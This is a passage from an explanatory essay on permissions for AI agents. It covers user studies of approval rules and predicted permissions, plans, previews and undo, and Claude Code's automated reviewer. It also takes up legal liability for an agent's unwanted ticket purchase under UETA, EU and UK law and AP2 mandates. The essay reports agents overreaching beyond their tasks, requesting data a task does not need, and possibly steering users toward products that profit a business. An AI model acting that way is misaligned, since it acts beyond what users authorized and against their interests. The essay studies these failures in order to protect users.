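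Yan's data don't show why they approved so much more. "Never" rules account for part of the difference because they blocked some actions before anyone was asked, but counting all of those as refusals would lower the approval rate only to 58%. People may also have felt that setting rules had already made them safe, or that any request their rules allowed must be acceptable.

Overreach is sometimes welcome. All 31 rule-setters who were asked whether the assistant could call the airport to confirm the flight said yes. Excluding that action, the approval rates are still 61% and 32%. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they would want in eight similar situations. When the assistant asked rule-setters about overreach of a kind they had said they would "never" want, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. They may have changed their minds for good reasons.

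Yan recruited some of the rule-setters later, without random assignment, but the people assigned at random showed a similar gap. No real money or messages were at stake, and the study took participants about 11 minutes on average, so it can't show how people would manage their rules over months. Participants reported feeling highly in control with all three systems, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how well a permission system protects them.

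The model that sorted the actions had flagged all seven cases of overreach. Blocking everything it flagged would have prevented all seven, but it would also have blocked three actions the user needed, including the ride to the airport. Asking the user kept the ride but let through nearly half of the overreach.

Yan suggests showing people how many prompts an "ask" rule is likely to produce, and proposing narrower rules as they make decisions. Someone who has repeatedly approved emails to one colleague could allow all emails to that colleague and still be asked about new recipients. Users would not have to set one rule for all email at once, but careless approvals would become permanent permissions.

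### Permissions predicted from past choices

Software could also answer permission requests for the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* reports a study in which 205 participants imagined they were training a personal assistant. They read short scenarios and decided whether the assistant could share particular data, such as a passport number with a travel service. For each item, they chose always, only this time, not this time or never. Each person answered 20 of these questions, and in five of them the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need.

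People's willingness to let the assistant share data automatically depended on the subject and on whether the assistant mistakenly asked for data it didn't need. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment data but only 22.2% of financial data. When the assistant asked only for necessary data, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% when it also asked for unnecessary data.

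The researchers then built a model that predicted each person's choices from their other answers and from the answers of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, and 94.4% on the quarter of requests where its confidence was highest. Its accuracy was 66.9% with no history of the person's choices and 77.7% with answers from one to four earlier requests.

These figures are less impressive than they look. About 69% of the decisions in the test were to share, so software that always shared would have been right more often than the model with no history, although the model would have withheld most of what people wanted to keep private. Even with a full history, the model would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share. The test also left out every case where people wanted the assistant to ask again next time, and those are probably the hardest to predict.

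The main problem with a model that predicts users' permission choices is that it learns their mistakes along with their preferences. Even a model that predicted every choice correctly would share data that the task didn't need, because users share such data themselves. Almost all participants (97.0%) did so at least once. When participants wrongly believed a task needed some piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

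Predicting a user's permission seems reasonable for their favorite films, where a mistake does little harm. For bank details, it removes a chance for the user to learn what they are sharing. If an assistant acted only on its most confident predictions, it would still have to ask about three-quarters of requests.

### Plans, previews and undo

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Apple researchers (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied what people would like to see while an agent works. Twenty employees of a large technology company asked an agent to book vacation rentals or shop online. A researcher in another room played the agent and sometimes deliberately picked the wrong option or got stuck.

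Participants wanted to be able to see what the agent was doing but didn't expect to watch it, since an agent they had to watch would save them little time. Some suggested a brief report with details they could open. They didn't need to hear that the agent had clicked the only button on a page, but wanted to know when it made a choice they hadn't specified.

Participants disagreed about when an agent should give them a plan. Some always wanted one so they could check that the agent had understood them, as the user in OpenAI's London example checks a list before the agent books anything. Others wanted a plan only for long, unfamiliar or risky tasks. Participants wanted plans to highlight steps such as payments, and the agent to tell them if it changed course. Otherwise, one said, "you've already agreed on a plan and that's not actually happening". Claude Code users reject plans far more often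 than permission prompts, so they probably give plans some thought.

Participants consistently wanted to confirm irreversible steps. One wanted the agent to log in and enter the payment details without interruption, then stop before the final click. How much they would let an agent do alone depended on the stakes, and one participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but not for something expensive. The study reports the preferences of 20 people who already knew about agents, and it doesn't show that such confirmations would lead to better decisions. But the participants wanted only a few questions at important moments, whereas Anthropic's testers could face more than 50 prompts in a session.

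At some of those moments, a preview would be better than a prompt because it shows the result instead of the command. A user can judge the text of an email or a list of files far more easily than a line of code. Most of the students whose email OpenClaw sent too soon wanted a preview. Previews work less well when a program's effects depend on what it finds when it runs, or when the result is a list of 3,000 emails to delete.

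Undo lets people judge an action after it happens instead of having to predict its result. Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted to go back to an earlier step and choose a different path without starting over. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an undo button afterwards. Either would avoid a prompt for every harmless action, but would help only users who notice the mistake in time. One of Apple's participants similarly said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" if nobody was watching. Most of an agent's actions are probably reversible, but some of the most harmful aren't, such as sending money to a fraudster.

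### Changing or withdrawing a permission

A user who undoes an action may also want to withdraw the permission behind it. Of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission they had given. Two of those allow changes only between sessions, which would not have helped the office manager during her six hours of invoices. Two other systems learn from whether users allow or deny each action, but give users no way to prevent or reverse that learning.

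Commercial agents did better, with exceptions. For example, the only ways Michael and Roesner could find to permanently withdraw Claude Cowork's access to a folder were to use the computer's own settings, where available, or to uninstall the app.

Editing an agent's permissions may not change what it can do. With *AC4A* (2026), a user can type "grant access to calendar for July to see my schedule" and review the permission that the software writes from it. But if two permissions overlap, the agent may keep its access after the user removes one, because the other still covers the same data. The user has to keep track of such overlaps, so the software would need to show what the agent can still do after each change.

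Michael and Roesner also looked for systems that require little work from the user, state permissions in a precise formal language, and enforce them with ordinary software instead of an AI model. None of the 21 systems does all three. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer that users could barely see or control. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers and 21 products and likewise concluded that every approach trades effort against security, although they based this on their own judgment, not on tests with users.

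Wang and colleagues found no product that relied on a model to check actions against the user's intentions, and they took this as evidence that human participation is indispensable. Four months later, Anthropic made roughly this kind of check the default for many of its users, so the earlier absence of such products probably reflected the state of the technology more than any lasting need for human approval.

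If auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An automated check can prevent harm without making the user's permission any better informed. For example, it might let an agent buy a safe product that the user doesn't want.

### Comparing the options

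The table compares these approaches by what they require the user to understand, when the user needs that understanding, and how they fail.

| Approach | What the user must understand | When | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | What this one action will do | Just before the action | People stop reading, or the prompt leaves out the effect |
| Plan agreed in advance | The main steps and limits | Before the work starts | The agent reaches a step that nobody foresaw |
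| Written rule | All the future actions it covers | When setting it, perhaps months earlier | It is too broad, or it says "ask" and settles nothing |
| Predicted permission | Which decisions the software will make for them | When turning it on | It copies past mistakes, and nobody notices a wrong guess |
| Automated review | What the reviewer will and won't block | When choosing the mode | It misses some dangerous actions and allows safe but unwanted ones |
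| Preview | The result on the screen | Just before it takes effect | It is too long to read, or can't show what a program will do |
| Undo | What has changed and how long they have to reverse it | Afterwards | They notice too late, or the action can't be reversed |

Rules also depend on software to recognize which actions they cover. In a simulation, Yan's software failed to apply a "never" rule to 14% of the tools the rule should have covered. For the most serious limits, removing access altogether is safer.

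The failures differ enough that it makes sense to combine approaches. The office manager could agree on a plan with a $5,000 limit for each payment and remove the agent's ability to delete anything. An automated reviewer could check the routine steps. Before any money moved, she would see a preview listing each supplier, the amount and whether the account number was new. The agent could move old records to a recoverable folder, and she would delete them herself after reading the list. She would have three things to read in six hours: the plan, the payments and the list of records.

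None of these experiments tested such a combination, and people may not read prompts carefully even when prompts are rare. Even early in their sessions, when they had seen few prompts, Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts would therefore help only if each one also made the danger much easier to see.

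## Who should bear the risk when users cannot understand what they authorize?

Even a good combination of plans, previews and automated checks will let some bad purchases through, and someone has to pay for them. Shavit and colleagues use the plane ticket to Japan to show that it can be hard to say who, because each party can blame the others. The model's developer could have made it more reliable. The company that built the agent could have required approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let an agent with known faults buy anything, and the airline could have insisted on a person's consent. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, so that someone has a reason to prevent it, but they make no firm recommendation about who that should be.

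Deciding who should bear a loss is harder when the purchase fits the request than when the agent makes an obvious mistake, such as buying a ticket to Japan for someone who wanted cake ingredients. Suppose Carol connects a payment card to an agent, lets it buy things without asking her, and types "get me to the Denver conference in May, under $900". The agent finds a refundable ticket for $790 and a non-refundable one for $640, and buys the cheaper one. By the time the organizers postpone the conference, it is too late to cancel the ticket, and Carol loses $640.

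The agent's choice would have suited most travelers. If p is the chance that the trip is canceled, the refundable ticket costs $790 × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $640 only if p is above 150/790, or about 19%. Carol had heard that the conference might move, but didn't mention it because she expected to see the ticket before the agent paid. The agent's provider knew that the agent would buy the cheapest fare without asking, but knew nothing about the conference.

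### Leaving the decision with the user

One position is that companies should explain more and leave the decision and the responsibility with the user. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, leans this way on consent, writing in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) that businesses should "empower consumers to fully understand what they have consented to or delegated". The regulators published the paper to encourage debate, not as policy, and they also want firms to remain accountable.

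The best argument for making users bear the risk is that they know things no provider can know, such as whether a conference might move or how much losing $640 would hurt. Users also want different things, and someone who would rather lose an occasional ticket than answer questions should be free to choose that. If providers had to pay for their users' choices, they would make those choices themselves. Sellers also need to be able to rely on a purchase without investigating what the buyer was thinking.

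The main objection is that disclosure often fails to produce understanding, as the tests of phone permissions showed. The DRCF itself warns of "consent fatigue", and notes that an agent may compare offers, accept terms and pay almost simultaneously, too fast for the user to follow. If a notice shifts responsibility to users without informing them, a company can protect itself by adding a sentence that few people read, and then has less reason to make the agent safer.

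### Giving agents only powers that users can grasp

Another answer is to withhold from agents any power whose consequences an ordinary user can't grasp. Carol's agent could search for flights and perhaps hold a seat, but not pay.

Shavit and colleagues support a milder version that would limit some actions and require approval for others, without banning every power that users misunderstand. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a DRCF member, does too. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), it expects people to trust agents when "autonomy is bounded clearly by user intent", and suggests requiring confirmation for high-risk actions.

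Limits on what an agent can do work even if nobody reads anything. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but they couldn't have approved a command the agent was unable to run. Limits also prevent disputes, because nobody has to work out afterwards what the user meant.

Strictly limiting agents' powers would make them less useful. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* gives the example of an agent that buys limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. An agent that had to wait for its user to wake up could miss them. The people who understand agents least may also gain the most from delegating. The CMA's research suggests that agents could help people with little time or confidence, including vulnerable consumers, compare tariffs and switch suppliers. A strict limit would take that help away. Providers could instead grant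 a power only to users who correctly answer a question about it, although this would still exclude some people who need help.

### Making providers loyal, careful and liable

On the third view, users' consent isn't enough to decide who bears the risk, so the law should put duties on providers. A duty of loyalty would require the agent to act in the user's interest, and a duty of care would require the provider to take reasonable steps against mistakes. The provider would also pay for losses from actions that would surprise a reasonable user.

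The CMA's research makes some similar points. It warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that earn more for a business but suit them less. It adds that even faithful agents make errors. In a case study of a shopping and finance agent, its suggested safeguards include "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions". That is narrower than paying for every surprise, and it would not cover Carol, whose agent stayed within her instructions.

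The argument for making providers pay is that they can prevent and absorb losses more easily than users can. Carol sees one bad purchase, while the provider sees the pattern across all its users and can change the agent. If an agent books a million trips and one in 2,000 ends in a $640 loss, the losses total $320,000, or 32 cents a trip, which most travelers would hardly notice in the price. Insurance could spread the cost further. Fortune (2026) describes a proposal called the Agentic Risk Standard, which would do for agents what escrow and insurance do for ordinary transactions.

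The main objection is that people take less care when someone else pays. If a refund were certain, Carol would have less reason to mention that the conference might move. If claims rose to one trip in 50, the cost would be $12.80 a trip, and careful users would pay for careless ones. A provider also can't easily tell whether a purchase surprised the user or the user changed their mind. Having users pay the first $50 or so of any loss would discourage some weak claims, but "surprising" would still be hard to define.

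### Carol's contract with the airline

Existing law answers part of the question. In the United States, the main state law on electronic contracts is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, an analysis by the law firm Proskauer.

Section 14 allows software acting for two parties to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the software did or the terms it reached (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*). UETA treats such software as a tool of the person who uses it. The intention needed to form a contract comes from programming and using the tool, so Carol doesn't need to have seen the ticket or understood its conditions. She very probably has a binding contract with the airline.

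Section 10, set out in West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, lets individuals undo some errors they make while dealing with *another* party's automated system. Suppose Carol books on the airline's website herself and types 11 tickets instead of one. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can undo the purchase, provided she notifies the airline promptly, returns or destroys what she received as instructed, and has not benefited from it. The airline can't remove this right in its terms. But it can avoid the rule with a confirmation screen that gives her a chance to catch the error, even if she clicks through without reading.

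This probably wouldn't help with the Denver ticket, because Carol didn't make a mistake on the airline's system; her own agent chose the fare. The ordinary law of mistake would apply instead, but it rarely releases a buyer when the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake, and it isn't clear that the agent made one.

UETA also leaves open whether the *provider* owes Carol anything, which would depend on their contract and on other law. In *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026), Foster, a Democrat in the US Congress, doubts there is enough legal certainty about what happens when an agent's payment goes wrong.

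### European and UK rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has the strictest definition of consent among these laws. Since May 2018, when a company relies on consent to use personal data, that consent has had to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The company must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Permission such as "use my data for anything the task needs" would probably not be specific enough.

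But the GDPR covers personal data, not purchases, and consent is only one of several grounds for using it. An airline can use a passenger's name without consent because it needs the name to carry out the contract. The GDPR might help Carol if her agent gave her medical details to an advertiser, but it wouldn't get her $640 back.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules on transparency and human oversight. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since August 2, 2026. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act shortly before then, but *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't affect this duty. The duty wouldn't have helped Carol, who knew she was using an AI agent but not that it would buy the ticket without showing it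 to her.

Article 14, on human oversight, is more relevant. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its abilities and limits, override it and stop it. Jenkins and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, access to the relevant facts, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and repairing problems. A user who is asleep while an agent buys a ticket has little of this. But Article 14 applies only to high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and an agent that books flights is unlikely to count. The article also hasn't taken effect. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an amending regulation that came into force on July 27, 2026 extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. AKOS gives December 2, 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in the Act's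 Annex III.

Of all EU law, product liability comes closest to making providers pay. Jenkins and colleagues note that the revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not that the maker was at fault. The new rules apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. They cover the destruction of personal files but not purely financial losses, so a user whose agent erased the family photos might have a claim, although Carol does not.

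Under the UK CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026), a business is responsible for its AI agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and the business may also have to compensate customers. In one of the CMA's examples, a service whose agent finds the cheapest deals should disclose how much of the market it searched and any links with suppliers.

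If Carol lived in the UK, these rules would help her if the provider had hidden a commission from the airline or misled her about when the agent would ask, but they would help less if the provider had described the agent accurately and the agent had done what she typed. The DRCF adds that existing rules on quality, fitness for purpose and unfair contract terms apply to agents, so a provider can't count on a clause that makes users bear every loss.

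### What a signed purchase mandate proves

The payments industry is working on better evidence of what users authorized. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. A FIDO group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is using AP2 as a foundation for specifications on purchases by agents.

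AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to buy. In one, the user is present and the shop prepares and signs the final checkout. The user sees it on a "Trusted Surface", a screen run by ordinary software instead of an AI model, and approves two signed records called mandates. The Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. Both contain a hash of the checkout, a short code calculated from its contents, so any later change to the price would be detectable.

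A user who will be away approves "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a final purchase. The agent later completes and signs "closed" mandates for a particular checkout, and software at the shop and the payment companies checks these against the limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. A sample in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lasts one hour.

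The user signs the agent's interpretation of the request. The agent has to state what it thinks it should buy, which can expose a misunderstanding, but only about things it mentions. Carol's open mandates might name three airlines, flights to Denver in May and a maximum of $900. The $640 ticket would pass every check. In AP2's first version, the signed intent could include whether a purchase had to be refundable. The current documentation defines only two kinds of limit on a checkout, one on shops and one on items. Developers can add other limits, or list only refundable fares as permitted items, but only if someone thinks to do so.

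The airline could also ask Carol to come back and choose. In one AP2 example, a concert seller has three kinds of seat that fit the user's request and asks the user to pick one. But the seller decides whether to ask, and AP2 expects sellers to weigh lost sales against returns and unhappy customers. An airline has less reason to ask when the ticket can't be returned.

Mandates would still protect users from many errors. If the agent had spent $1,200, Carol could prove she had set a $900 limit. Mandates also protect shops from customers who approve a purchase and later deny it. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a related shopping standard, explains that companies keep mandates as evidence of consent and may check them months later.

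But a valid signature shows only that someone with access to the key approved certain content. AP2 describes verified mandates as evidence of what the user "saw", but Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands even though they saw them. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign with its own key after the user consents, in which case the shop has the provider's word that the user agreed.

AP2 makes the Trusted Surface responsible for obtaining "informed user consent", but its specification includes no test of whether the user understood. For expensive, irreversible purchases, the Trusted Surface could display one question, such as "How much will you get back if you cancel?", and store the answer with the mandate. A correct answer would be far better evidence of understanding than a fingerprint. Because the question would add a step, it would make sense only for a small share of purchases.

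### Who pays for Carol's ticket?

The table shows who would bear the $640 loss under each position. It includes two variations, one in which Carol approved the final ticket and one in which she had asked for a refundable fare.

| Position | The grant didn't mention refunds | Carol approved a screen saying "non-refundable" | Carol had asked for a refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better disclosure | Carol, if the provider had explained that the agent could buy such tickets | Carol | The provider |
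| Limited powers | The provider, for letting the agent pay without asking | Carol | The provider |
| Provider duties | The provider, if the purchase would surprise a reasonable user | Carol, unless the agent had steered her | The provider |

The positions differ mainly on the broad grant. AP2's first version listed common disputes and the evidence that would help settle each. The list includes a wrong item that the user approved and a purchase that broke the user's signed limits, but not a purchase that kept to the limits and still surprised the user. AP2 also leaves it to the payment networks to allocate liability, so even a perfect record wouldn't settle who pays.

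In Carol's case, the provider should probably bear the loss if it never told her that the agent would buy non-refundable tickets without asking. She had the information about the conference but no reason to think it mattered. The provider could have given her a reason by adding a sentence to the screen where she allowed purchases: "I'll buy the cheapest fare, even if you can't get your money back." If she had seen that sentence and still not mentioned the conference, she should bear the loss.

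This rule gives each of them a reason to share what the other doesn't know. It also doesn't require a full account of the agent's powers, only a sentence about one consequence, shown when she is deciding. Some people would still miss it, just as some of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved unsafe requests with the consequence on the screen. A sentence on a setup screen is therefore not enough for a $6,000 ticket, and the provider should have the agent stop and ask before it pays.

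The answer should also depend on who is using the agent. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a doctor who uses a diagnostic agent in a hospital may bear more responsibility for it than a person using a consumer app. Similarly, a corporate travel manager who books 300 flights a year knows that cheap fares are usually nonrefundable, and could reasonably bear the loss even if the provider had never mentioned refunds.
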